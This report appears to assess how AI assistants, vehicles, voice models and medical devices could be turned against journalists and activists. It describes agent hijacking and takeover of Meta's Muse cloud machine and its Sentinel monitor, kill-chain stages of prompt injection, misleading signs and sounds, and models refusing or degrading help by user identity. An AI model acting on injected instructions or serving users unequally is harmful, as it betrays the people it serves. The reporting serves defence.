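Meta had planned for this kind of attack. Each user's agent runs on its own cloud computer, where a monitoring system called Sentinel is supposed to check everything the agent sends out, and the agent is not supposed to have access to the user's passwords and login tokens. After hijacking the agent, NebuSec's researchers exploited ordinary software flaws to take full control of the cloud computer, which gave them the stored credentials, the saved files and control of Sentinel. According to NebuSec, the attack succeeded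 even though each of Meta's controls worked as designed.

The researchers did not break out of that one machine into the shared server beneath it or into other people's agents. This is an important success for Meta, because it means a single hostile page could not have exposed millions of users at once. It is much less reassuring for someone who is targeted individually, since the attacker wants only that person's machine.

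NebuSec says that Muse's team fixed everything before publication, but Meta has not publicly confirmed this. NebuSec tested only Muse, so its result cannot be assumed to apply to OpenAI's Dots. The two products are similar, but different companies built their protections, and one product's could be considerably stronger than the other's.

The Muse case also shows that manipulating an AI system and breaking into a device can be parts of the same attack. NebuSec first deceived the agent, then used conventional hacking on the computer it ran on. A state that already pays for unpublished software flaws to get into phones could spend the same money on breaking into a cloud machine, with a hijacked agent as the way in.

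### How far the intrusions went

*Kill chain* is the security industry's name for the sequence of stages in an intrusion. *The Promptware Kill Chain* adapts it to AI systems and names seven stages:

- initial access, when hostile text enters the assistant's input
- privilege escalation, when the assistant does something it should refuse
- reconnaissance, when the attack discovers what the assistant can reach
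- persistence, when the effect outlasts a single exchange
- command and control, when the attacker can send new orders
- lateral movement, when the attack spreads to other apps, agents or people
- action on the objective, which is the theft or other harm itself.

The paper rates 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. Three completed two stages, eleven completed three, thirteen completed four and nine completed five, the most that any completed. The table below gives its ratings for some of the attacks on assistants that ordinary people use.

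| Demonstration | Stages | Stages it did not complete |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT memory, September 2024 | 4 | Reconnaissance, command and control, lateral movement |
| ChatGPT under remote control, October 2024 | 5 | Reconnaissance, lateral movement |
| Gemini invitations, August 2025 | 5 | Reconnaissance, command and control |
| ZombieAgent on ChatGPT, January 2026 | 5 | Reconnaissance, command and control |
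| Reprompt on Microsoft Copilot, January 2026 | 5 | Reconnaissance, lateral movement |
| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | 3 | Reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement |

Attacks have become longer. None of the three cases from 2023 went beyond three stages, while 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026 completed four or five. This is probably partly because the products changed. Nobody could have demonstrated persistence or movement to other apps on an assistant with no memory and no connection to those apps. The paper also covers cases its authors considered prominent, and a long, elaborate attack is more likely to become prominent. Ben Nassi, one of its authors, led the Gemini study, which is among the cases with the highest ratings.

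The number of stages in an attack is a poor guide to its harm. The attack with the clearest financial loss in the set, which took $47,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet that an AI controlled, needed only three stages. Rehberger's first memory attack scores one lower than the Gemini invitations, yet a spy would surely prefer a copy of every future conversation to control of a boiler. The paper also defines persistence broadly, since it includes a hostile invitation that merely stays in the calendar.

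Only two of the 36, the ChatGPT attack of October 2024 and Reprompt, reached the command-and-control stage through the AI itself. In the others, the attacker had to decide in advance what to take or fall back on ordinary malicious software. Phone spyware lets its operator look around the phone and change plans, which is a large part of its value to an intelligence agency.

Only one case included reconnaissance. Researchers seldom need it because they choose the product before they start, as in the Gemini study. MemGhost may reduce attackers' need for reconnaissance too, because the same tool worked on several agents and models.

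The paper's ratings end before the Muse, Grok and Zenity results of 2026, and its definition excludes conventional software flaws. Under that definition, the first part of the NebuSec attack would count, but the capture of the cloud computer would not.

### How much the demonstrations prove

Most of the testers work for companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. Adversa's post about Grok, for example, is on a site that invites visitors to book a product demonstration. This commercial interest affects how the companies label their findings, but it doesn't make the findings false, and a firm that invented a flaw in a famous product would soon be found out. The labels "zero-click" and "chat histories" both slightly overstate what the experiments showed, and someone who read only the headlines would overestimate how helpless the victims were.

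Publication bias is a bigger problem. A researcher who fails to hijack Muse has nothing to present at a conference, so failures rarely become public. We therefore don't know how many attempts were made, and can infer little from the published successes about how often a typical attempt would work. However, Zhang and colleagues published the complete failure of simple emails against two strong models. Adversa AI also reported that its success rate against Gemini had fallen sharply over the summer of 2026, although that test concerned forbidden content, not the theft of a user's data.

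As in the Gemini study, the accounts also belonged to the researchers, so they could be sure that the user would ask for the necessary summary. This assumption matters least for attacks that arrive by email, because a personal agent may read the mail unprompted. Attacks that depend on a web page require the victim's agent to open that page, which may not be much of an obstacle with a journalist, whose job involves looking into links from strangers.

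Still, apart from MemGhost, which ran on the researchers' own installations, the main demonstrations used services that the public was using at the time, with the provider's protections in place. The companies' responses also provide some confirmation. OpenAI changed its Mac app in response to Rehberger, and Microsoft patched Copilot Personal. Independent teams sometimes find the same weakness. In August 2026, two security firms, PromptArmor and Varonis, separately got Rovo, the assistant of the software company Atlassian, to send workplace data to an outside server.

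The developers do not dispute the general point. In December 2025, while defending its AI browser, Atlas, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams on the web (Fortune, 2025). The company had a commercial reason to sound more optimistic.

So a skilled team could very likely hijack some widely used assistants under favourable conditions in 2025 and 2026. How often this would work against a stranger is unknown. MemGhost's success rates ranged from 1.8% to 91.1%, depending on the model and conditions, and Adversa's 40% comes from too different a setting to average with them.

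The demonstrations also show very little about whether anyone has done this to a real person. Varonis found no evidence that attackers had used the Copilot flaws, and Adversa reported no use of the Grok attack outside its own tests. NebuSec did not say whether anyone had accessed Muse users' data before the fixes, and Meta, which would be in the best position to know, has not commented.

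## Experiments and incidents with vehicles, voice assistants and medical devices

Most of the attacks on assistants would expose the victim's information or lose them money. An attacker who wanted to injure the victim would probably need a machine that moves, such as a car, or one that keeps a person alive, such as an insulin pump. Researchers have been attacking such machines for more than a decade, and in 2024 a state killed and maimed people with devices the victims carried in their pockets.

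How much an experiment or incident should worry a particular journalist or activist depends on whether the attack worked on a product people can buy, whether it could single out one person, and whether the attacker had to be nearby. It also matters whether AI was involved, since in many of the best-known cases it was not.

| Case | Did it affect a product on sale? | Could it single out one person? | Did the attacker have to be close? | Did it fool an AI? |
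|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered road signs | One of four cars in the largest test | Hardly, since every passing car sees the sign | Only to put the sign in place | Yes |
| Leading a self-driving car off its route | No, the physical test used a small model car | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Written signs that mislead robots and drones | No, only research set-ups | Partly | Only to put the sign in place | Yes |
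| Sounds that mislead voice models | Yes, but only as audio files | Hardly, if played aloud | Yes, if played aloud | Yes |
| Jeep Cherokee, 2015 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Insulin pumps and pacemakers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pagers in Lebanon, 2024 | The attackers made the devices themselves | A chosen group, and whoever stood near them | No | No |

Most of the attacks that could pick out one person involved no AI. Those that fooled an AI would mostly affect whoever came along.

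### Altered road signs

Many new cars have a camera that reads traffic signs. The car usually shows the sign on the dashboard, and some cars also react to it on their own.

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) describes the best-known experiment, in which researchers altered a real stop sign so that an image-recognition program took it for a different sign. A person would still have seen a stop sign, though a defaced one. The program misread it in every image from the laboratory and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car.

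That program was a research model, not part of any car on sale. It was also a classifier, which names the sign in a picture that shows little else. A car's software must first find the sign in a view of the whole street, which requires a detector. Another team tested standard detectors and titled its reply *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). The stop-sign team had shared its data with these critics, which makes the reply more convincing.

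Later researchers did fool detectors, so the qualifier "currently" was justified. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-reading system, in a real car under realistic driving conditions. This showed that the attacks did not work only on research models. But we can infer little about other systems from a success on one, and victims drive many different cars.

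### Four cars on sale

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested how far the laboratory results carried over to commercial cars. They recreated three published attacks meant to stop a car from noticing a stop sign or a speed limit sign. For the tests they used four car models from 2023 and 2024, each from one of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States.

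Car makers keep their software secret, so the researchers prepared the attacks on publicly available models and hoped they would also work on the cars. In the original papers, such attacks had worked on unfamiliar models 51.6% of the time on average.

The attacks mostly failed on the real cars. The team tried 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, three times each. The attack failed every time in 28 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, which still read speed limits correctly. One attack that had worked on an unnamed commercial car in its original paper failed on all four cars.

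The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, but this is not the chance that an attack would work on a given drive, because the results were all or nothing. The risk to a potential target depends on which car they own. Owners cannot learn from the paper whether their car was vulnerable. The researchers told all the manufacturers about their results and agreed not to identify the cars, so they published a list of five models without revealing which four they had tested.

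Wang and colleagues think a feature they found in three of the four cars is part of the explanation. Once such a car recognises a sign, even for a second, it keeps the sign in memory until it has driven past the spot. The memory lasted at least a minute after the researchers removed the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack therefore has to work throughout the approach, but earlier researchers counted an attack as effective if it worked in most of the images. When the team recalculated the older results to allow for this, the attacks' average success rate against unfamiliar models fell from 39.1% to 12.6%.

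The feature can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that two attacks fooled had it. Another, simpler reason is probably that each manufacturer trains its own model, and an attack prepared on a different model often doesn't work on it. The memory also doesn't protect against a false sign, because detecting it once would be enough to fool the car. The team did not test false signs on the cars.

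The researchers also tested only at five miles an hour, on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. Three failures prove little, since an attack that worked 60% of the time would still fail three times in a row about 6% of the time. But all 84 runs in the 28 unsuccessful combinations failed, so it is unlikely that many of these attacks had a good chance of working. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. This seems generous, because it counts every car the brands sold, and the team tested only one model from each.

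In these tests, an attack succeeded if the car failed to show the sign to its driver, who could still see it through the windscreen. Attacks on a car that drives itself could do more harm, though fooling one component may not affect how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which attacks made a detector miss its object more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the complete driving software, which also tracks objects and plans ahead. It also cites an altered road surface that made a lane-keeping system leave its lane within the time a driver needs to react. According to *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025), most studies ignore the safety mechanisms that cars already have. That study included them, but only in simulation.

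An altered road sign is poorly suited to attacking one person, because everyone who drives past sees it and the victim may own one of the cars that the alteration doesn't affect.

### Attacks on one chosen vehicle

*Beyond Crash* (2026) describes how an attacker could drive near a self-driving car and mislead its cameras, so that it takes wrong turns and follows a route the attacker has chosen. For some people at risk, arriving at the wrong place could be worse than a crash.

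The researchers attacked two driving models and ran a physical test with a small model car, but they did not divert a full-sized car with a passenger inside. An attacker would have to follow the victim and know which driving software the car used. The passenger might also notice the wrong turning and try to stop the car.

The best evidence that someone can attack one particular car dates from 2015 and involves no AI. That year, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while a Wired reporter, who had agreed to the test, drove it on a motorway. They reached the car through its mobile internet connection and disabled its transmission. Fiat Chrysler, the manufacturer, recalled 1.4 million vehicles to update their software.

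The Jeep attack worked on a production car, could target a single vehicle, and could be carried out from far away. None of the later experiments on car AI described here has all three features. Miller and Valasek needed conventional software flaws, which the manufacturer could fix with an update. A misread sign is harder to correct because the model misclassifies it even though the camera and software are working normally.

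### Written signs that give orders

Developers of robots, drones and self-driving cars have begun to use vision-language models, which process both images and text. Such a model can write a plan from a camera image, and other software turns the plan into movement. Because the model can read, a written sign in front of the camera can work as a prompt injection, so the attacker doesn't need access to the machine or its software.

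Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested misleading signs on models that landed a drone, drove a car and tracked a vehicle from the air. Plain signs sometimes failed. In two examples, the driving model detected pedestrians crossing and correctly stopped, although the sign told it to go. The researchers then used a computer search to find better signs, which succeeded in up to 72.8% of cases for the drone, 81.8% for the car and 95.5% for the tracker. In a simulation of a complete landing, the drone always chose the safer of two rooftops when there was no sign, but with a sign on the other roof, which was covered in debris, it landed there in 92% of runs.

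They also photographed a scene from the position of a small robot vehicle facing an obstacle, with and without a sign, and asked AI models what the vehicle should do. The answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o was to drive forward in about 4% of cases without the sign and about 90% with it. For InternVL, an open model, the share rose from 17% to about 50%. Even with no attack, InternVL would have driven into the obstacle about one time in six, so it is not ready to control a vehicle.

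*CHAI* assumes an attacker who knows the developer's instructions to the model. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes one who knows little more than the name of the system and cannot hear what the user asks it. Across ten models, its signs succeeded between 70% and 98% of the time in simulation, and more than 80% of the time on a ground vehicle with a camera.

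Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) report much lower rates in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*. They placed printed notes beside a robot arm whose task was to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. The notes misled GPT-4o in 27.0% of trials, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4%, and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B in 5.0%. The models produced written instructions for the arm from photographs of the table, and no robot moved in these trials.

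The gap is largely due to how much effort went into the attacks. Samarakoon and colleagues averaged results over a fixed list of 20 notes, including weak ones, while the other two teams searched for signs that worked well and reported results for those. Similarly, simple emails often failed to plant false memories in personal agents, while optimised ones often succeeded. A determined attacker would presumably do better than the lower figures suggest.

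The three teams attacked general-purpose models in tests with simulators, photographs or research vehicles, not products on sale. The makers of a finished car or drone might add protections that the test set-ups lack. Ling and colleagues note that the models are still too slow for the safety-critical parts of driving and mostly play a supporting role there. They describe a more immediate use, asking an assistant with a camera for directions inside a shopping centre. A false sign could send the person the wrong way, although they could still look around and decide not to go.

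To target one person with a sign, an attacker has to put it where that person's machine will read it, and other passing machines may read it too. People can also read the sign, so a bystander could remove or report it. The attacker has to visit the place beforehand but can be elsewhere when the machine reads the sign.

Developers can't solve the problem by making their models ignore all signs, because the models must obey some of them. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) shows this with edited street scenes. An unprotected model turned right because of an advertisement, and drove on despite a "Road Closed" sign. The paper's defence, which checks whether a sign is relevant and agrees with the rest of the scene, got both cases right. Samarakoon and colleagues found that simple defences also helped a great deal, but warned that some could impair tasks that require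 a robot to read labels.

Burbano and colleagues add that a machine could accept orders only from trusted people. That might work for a smart speaker in a family home, where the list of such people is short, but it would fail on a public street, where a driverless car has to respond to unfamiliar road workers. They conclude that the machine has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate in its situation, which is much harder to build than a filter.

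### Sounds that mislead voice assistants

Some AI models now process sound without first turning speech into text. Researchers have found sounds that work as instructions to such a model, although a person hears only noise or notices nothing unusual.

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) reports the test closest to a commercial product, an attack on three voice models from Microsoft and the French company Mistral that developers can build into their own products. For one kind of misbehaviour, the attack succeeded between 57% and 97% of the time, depending on the model. On a Mistral model that the researchers had not used to prepare their recordings, it succeeded more than 37% of the time for every kind of misbehaviour except delivering a phishing message.

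These rates overstate how well the attack would work on a real person. The researchers used only recordings that had already succeeded against models on their own computers. They also sent the recordings to the companies' services as files, so the sound never had to travel through a room.

*Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) tested noise that was played through the air, recorded and then passed to Qwen2-Audio, an openly available model. Some versions of the noise never worked, while others succeeded at least 70% of the time. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) found in tests in a physical room that success depended on the distance from the source and on the sound conditions. An attack may therefore be much harder in a living room with a television on than in a quiet laboratory.

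Attacks through the air require a sound source near the victim, and they affect every vulnerable assistant within earshot. *Attacker's Noise* describes this as a danger because one sound could reach many people at once, but it is a disadvantage for an attacker targeting one person, since other people's devices may react and draw attention to the attack.

The effects of a successful attack would depend on what the assistant can do, such as whether it can control the home, as Gemini can. These experiments targeted models, which are only one part of a finished product. A household assistant may also check who is speaking or ask for confirmation, and the success rates above don't account for such steps.

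### Insulin pumps and heart implants

A false command could kill someone most directly through an insulin pump or a pacemaker. The security problems of these devices are fairly well documented, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues public notices about flaws in medical devices. The FDA's *Cybersecurity* page lists such notices from 2013 to January 2025. In each case, the agency states that it knows of no patient injured or killed by a security incident, and of no specific device in clinical use that was purposely targeted.

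In 2016, an independent research firm found weaknesses in heart implants from St. Jude Medical, which later became part of Abbott. In August 2017, the FDA announced a recall of six pacemaker models implanted in 465,000 people in the United States. Josh Corman of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told reporters that this was the first cybersecurity recall of its kind to affect implanted devices, according to Nextgov's *FDA alerts on pacemaker recall for cyber flaw* (2017).

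The recall required only a software update, not surgery. The update was done at a clinic and took about three minutes, the American Hospital Association reported. The FDA and Abbott advised against removing the devices as a precaution. The flaws could have allowed an intruder to change the heart's pacing or run down the battery. According to IBTimes UK, the US Department of Homeland Security said that only a highly skilled person near the patient could do this.

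In 2019, Medtronic, another large manufacturer, had a flaw that was harder to fix. Someone nearby could connect to certain older MiniMed insulin pumps and change their settings or stop the insulin, which could be fatal. A Medtronic spokeswoman explained that the pumps could not receive wireless updates, ExecutiveGov reported, so patients had to exchange them to be safe from the flaw. About 4,000 American patients used these pumps, and Medtronic offered them replacements, according to the American Hospital Association (2019).

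In 2022, Medtronic found a flaw in its newer MiniMed 600 series while testing its own products. According to MassDevice, it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw. The FDA warned that an intruder could make the pump deliver too much or too little insulin, but only if they were nearby while the owner was connecting the pump to another part of the system. This opportunity was much narrower than in 2019, which shows how much a device's design can limit an attacker even when it contains a mistake.

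One of the pumps in that series, the MiniMed 670G, adjusts the patient's background insulin automatically, based on glucose sensor readings. Automated dosing is the closest these devices come to AI, but the 670G uses a control formula rather than a model trained on data, though newer systems may differ. The flaw was in the wireless link between the components, so an intruder could have sent false commands to the pump without having to deceive the software that decides the dose. None of the notices on the FDA's list describes an attack on an AI component. Still, software that changes a dose without asking leaves patients fewer chances to notice something wrong.

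In October 2026, *Hacket pacemaker* (Jørgenrud, 2026) reported that students at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology had run their own code on a pacemaker. *Hacking a Biotronik cardiac pacemaker* (Laskov, 2026) summarises what appears to be the same research. Shayan Alinejad, Kristian Karlsen and Marie Moe, who depends on a pacemaker herself, found that a Biotronik pacemaker lacked several basic protections. They demonstrated some attacks on the device from close by.

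An attack on an implant or pump can single out one person almost perfectly, because the device is attached to that person. The attacker has to know that the victim has a vulnerable device and then get close to it. Getting close is a serious obstacle for a foreign government whose target lives abroad, but much less of one for an abusive partner, who may be able to press the pump's buttons anyway.

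Information about who has which device can also leak. In April 2026, intruders had access to Medtronic's corporate network for nearly a week. According to SC Media's *Medtronic warns patients of data exposure following April cyberattack* (2026), the exposed data included names, contact details and health information that the company had collected for purposes such as product updates. The extortion group ShinyHunters claimed to have taken more than nine million records. Medtronic said the attack had not affected the safety or function of its devices, and that it had no evidence of the data appearing online. The stolen data could help someone find out whether a particular politician has a pump, though it would not allow them to control it.

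The lack of known victims is fairly strong evidence that attacks on these devices are rare, but weaker evidence that nobody has ever tried one. The FDA depends largely on reports from manufacturers, hospitals and patients, and a doctor who treats someone for dangerously low blood sugar would have little reason to suspect an attack.

Ordinary faults also injure far more people than any recorded attack, and an attack could be mistaken for a fault. In November 2026, the FDA announced the recall of certain Tandem Mobi insulin pumps because false alarms could stop the delivery of insulin. Tandem Diabetes had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026). For most people who use a pump, even most activists, such a fault is a more realistic danger than an assassination attempt.

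Regulators have become stricter. A US law on the cybersecurity of medical devices took effect in March 2023, and the FDA's guidance of June 2025 sets out the security information that manufacturers should submit before they can sell a connected device. The FDA acknowledges that nobody can eliminate the threats entirely. Devices that patients already had when the law took effect, such as pacemakers, will also remain in use for years.

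### The exploding pagers in Lebanon

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded across Lebanon at about the same time. They belonged mainly to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party. Similar explosions took place in Syria, and handheld radios exploded the next day. According to the United Nations' *Urgently Calling for Ceasefire, Senior Officials, Speakers Warn Security Council*, Lebanon's health ministry counted 37 dead, including two children, and more than 3,400 injured. UN human rights experts said that around 500 people suffered severe eye injuries and that medical workers were among the dead (OHCHR, 2024).

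In November 2024, the office of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, confirmed that he had approved the pager attack on Hezbollah, as DW's *Israel's PM acknowledges approval of Hezbollah pager attack* (2024) reported. By then, Lebanese officials had raised the death toll to 39.

Two retired Israeli intelligence agents later described the preparations on American television, and Superville (2024) summarises their account in *Former agents explain how Israel got its exploding pager plan to work*. The operation began about ten years earlier with radios that contained hidden explosives. The pagers followed in 2022, after Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, learned that Hezbollah was buying pagers from a Taiwanese company, Gold Apollo. Mossad worked with Gold Apollo through shell companies, and neither Gold Apollo nor Hezbollah knew that Mossad was involved. By September 2024,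 Hezbollah members were carrying 5,000 of the pagers.

The attackers had controlled the pagers from the start, so they did not need to hack them after Hezbollah bought them, and no AI was involved. Hezbollah had chosen this old technology to avoid Israeli surveillance and location tracking. Giving up smartphones may well have protected its members from spyware, but it also meant that thousands of them carried a device from the same supplier.

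The attackers chose which organisation to target but could not choose each victim. The agents said they had meant to hurt only the person holding the pager, but the attack killed two children, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was precise. Amnesty International (2024) concluded that the planners could not have verified who was near each device or whether only fighters had received them. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, told the Security Council that targeting thousands of people without knowing who had the devices violated international human rights law. Israel's representative replied by pointing to Hezbollah's rocket attacks on Israeli civilians and said Israel would use any means within its rights to defend its citizens.

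The case is the strongest evidence that a state will use people's own devices to injure them, but it shows much less about the danger to a lone reporter or dissident. The operation took place during an armed conflict, required years of preparation and several front companies, and worked because a single organisation bought the same device in bulk. Someone who buys a phone in an ordinary shop gives an attacker no comparable opportunity.

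One of the agents said that Mossad had "already moved on to the next thing". He also said that the agency wanted its enemies to feel vulnerable, and the remark serves that purpose whether or not it is true.

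## Attacks through the model's developer or the service provider

Mossad reached Hezbollah's members through the supply of their pagers. A government that wanted to use an AI assistant against its owner could similarly go to the company that provides it, and would not have to trick the owner or the AI.

The developer that trains a model and the provider that runs it for users may be different companies. OpenAI does both for ChatGPT, but anyone with enough computers can run a model that its developer has released for download, and the answers may depend on who runs it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asked several models 100 questions on subjects that are sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, answered quite differently from a group of mostly Western models, but the copy of DeepSeek-R1 that Amazon hosts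 did not.

Governments can influence both model developers and service providers. The Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies, academics and rights groups, lists five means in its *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* (2025): hard governance, soft governance, investment, procurement and informal influence. Informal influence is the hardest to document because it may consist of only a phone call.

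A government could use this influence to obtain records of what someone has told an assistant, or to change what the assistant does. There is good evidence that governments obtain such records. There is much less evidence that they change an assistant's behaviour, and none of it concerns a single chosen person.

### Demands for people's conversations

The first known US federal warrant to OpenAI for user data became public in October 2025. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes how Homeland Security Investigations agents were trying to identify the administrator of several websites that hosted child abuse material. The administrator told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and repeated some of the prompts and replies. The agents obtained a warrant for information about whoever had entered those prompts, including the person's other conversations,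 name, address and payment data. OpenAI sent them a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public. The law firm Winston & Strawn (2025) identifies the case as *U.S. v. Hoehner*, in the District of Maine.

Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar who writes for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, thought this warrant was narrow enough, because only one account was likely to match such specific exchanges. She was more worried about later ones. In a "reverse" search, the police start with evidence rather than a suspect, such as a phrase typed into a search engine, and ask the company who typed it. A broad reverse search could identify everyone who had asked a chatbot about a certain protest. She also expects such requests about abortion and immigration status.

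Google's location data provides a precedent. After Google began complying with warrants for data on everyone who had been in a particular place, such warrants grew to more than a quarter of all those it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored the data so that it could no longer comply.

The FBI has also used a warrant to obtain a suspect's prompts to Grok from xAI (Pfefferkorn, 2026, *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*). The FBI already knew who the suspect was. Pfefferkorn argues that prompts and replies count as the contents of communications under US law, so the government needs a warrant to get them, and that the government's conduct suggests it agrees.

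OpenAI's policy is to release conversations to US law enforcement only in response to a valid warrant or equivalent, except in emergencies. xAI has a vaguer policy, under which it asks for legal process "such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant". A subpoena is usually much easier to get than a warrant because it doesn't require a judge to find probable cause.

OpenAI accepts subpoenas for what it calls non-content data, which includes a user's name, email address, payment information and transaction history. For someone who relies on anonymity, the name may be the most dangerous item in the account. US agencies have already tried to use subpoenas to identify people who post online. According to the EFF, a digital rights group, the Department of Homeland Security sent Reddit 21 administrative subpoenas in the second half of 2025. The department's immigration enforcement agency had to withdraw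 some of its subpoenas, which EFF believes violated users' right to free speech, after users or companies objected. None of the subpoenas EFF lists is known to have sought AI conversations.

### How many demands, and what the companies hand over

OpenAI's transparency reports show a steep rise in government requests for user data. The table below combines figures for two half-years from OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* with the latest figures from its *Trust & transparency* page.

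| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The total rose from 71 to 794 in eighteen months. OpenAI usually complies with requests for content. In the second half of 2025 it disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 such requests, covering 84 accounts. It did so for only one of the ten emergency requests, which rely on a danger of death or serious injury instead of a court's approval.

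Anthropic receives far fewer government requests. Its *Government Requests Report* for the second half of 2025 lists two requests for content, covering eight accounts, and 20 for other data. Anthropic provided data for both content requests and for seven of the others. It had received no requests of any kind in the first half of the year.

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so OpenAI handed over conversations from roughly one account in ten million in that half-year. This is reassuring for most people, but it is a poor guide to a particular activist's risk, because governments don't choose accounts at random. The report does not break the requests down by country or by what the police were investigating, so readers can't tell whether any of the 84 accounts belonged to a journalist.

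National security demands are even harder to count. US law lets companies publish only broad ranges, so OpenAI reports 0 to 249 such demands, affecting 0 to 249 accounts, for the second half of 2025. These could include demands for content under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Anthropic publishes its range only after a year's delay. The latest range in its report for late 2025 is 0 to 99, for all of 2024.

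Private parties, as well as governments, can demand records. In April 2026 OpenAI published instructions for serving it with a civil subpoena. A former partner in a custody case or a company suing a reporter might try this. OpenAI promises to notify the user before it discloses anything, "where legally possible and appropriate". Its figures for government requests do not include civil subpoenas.

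Personal agents will probably increase the amount of data that governments can obtain through demands to AI companies. Abdalla (2026), in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, reports a discussion in which Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that an agent connected to someone's email or browser may have access to private messages, browsing history, screenshots and login details. A government can get this data from the company only if the company has kept it and can link it to the user.

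Legal demands for records pass all four of this report's tests of realism, at least for criminal suspects: governments want the data, can get it, can single out one person, and have done so. Governments have the same motive and means when people are at risk because of their work or beliefs, but no public case shows a government obtaining a journalist's or dissident's AI conversations this way. A demand for records doesn't involve manipulating the AI, and in a country with independent courts it may be proper.

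### A government order that changed who could use a model

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could change an assistant's availability within hours. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government was concerned about a reported way of getting round the models' safety features. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026) reported that night that Anthropic had decided it could comply only by cutting off everyone.

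The government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his department could reimpose the restrictions.

Nothing suggests that the order was aimed at any particular user, and it was crude, since the company apparently had no reliable way to tell foreign users from American ones. But it shows that a government can make a developer withdraw a product from a whole class of people at very short notice.

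Developers sometimes refuse government demands. According to Fortune, Anthropic refused earlier in 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Department of Defense designated the company a "supply-chain risk". That dispute was about the government's own use of the models, but it shows that a developer can be penalized for refusing.

### Models that respond differently to different people

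An assistant could also harm some people without anyone targeting them, if it had learned to treat their group worse. Researchers test for this by sending the same question many times while changing only what the user says about themselves.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) did this with assistants from six developers. In one test, invented users with different political views asked about Catalan independence. One assistant refused almost everybody. Another answered most users but tended to agree with them, on average strongly opposing independence for strong unionists and strongly favouring it for strong supporters of independence. A third answered 56% of the questions from strong unionists but only 5% of those from strong supporters of independence.

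Other results are mixed on whether refusals depend on who the user is. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave models a short biography of the user. Overall, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, refused 29.7% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 17.9% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna 2.4%. For the two Llama models in the study, refusals varied by 8 to 17 percentage points with the user's ideology or race, and much less with gender, age or education. But *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that 13 models rarely refused political questions, whatever identity the user stated. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) found no refusals when users of different ages, genders and nationalities asked two models for career advice, though the tone of the replies varied.

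The differences therefore depend on the model and the subject. An assistant's refusal to discuss independence with a Catalan activist is irritating and arguably unfair, but the activist can ask a different assistant. A hidden difference in the quality of help would be more dangerous.

### DeepSeek-R1 and code for disfavoured groups

The best-known evidence of such a difference is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American security company, wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of whom the model was working for. Some described an ordinary business, while others mentioned places or groups that the Chinese authorities consider sensitive, such as Tibet, the Uyghurs, or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. None of the descriptions was relevant to the tasks. The researchers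 sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model.

They ran DeepSeek-R1 directly, to exclude any effect from filters in DeepSeek's app, and compared it with several other models. An AI judge scored the security of the code. The judge identified insecure code with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a person also scored.

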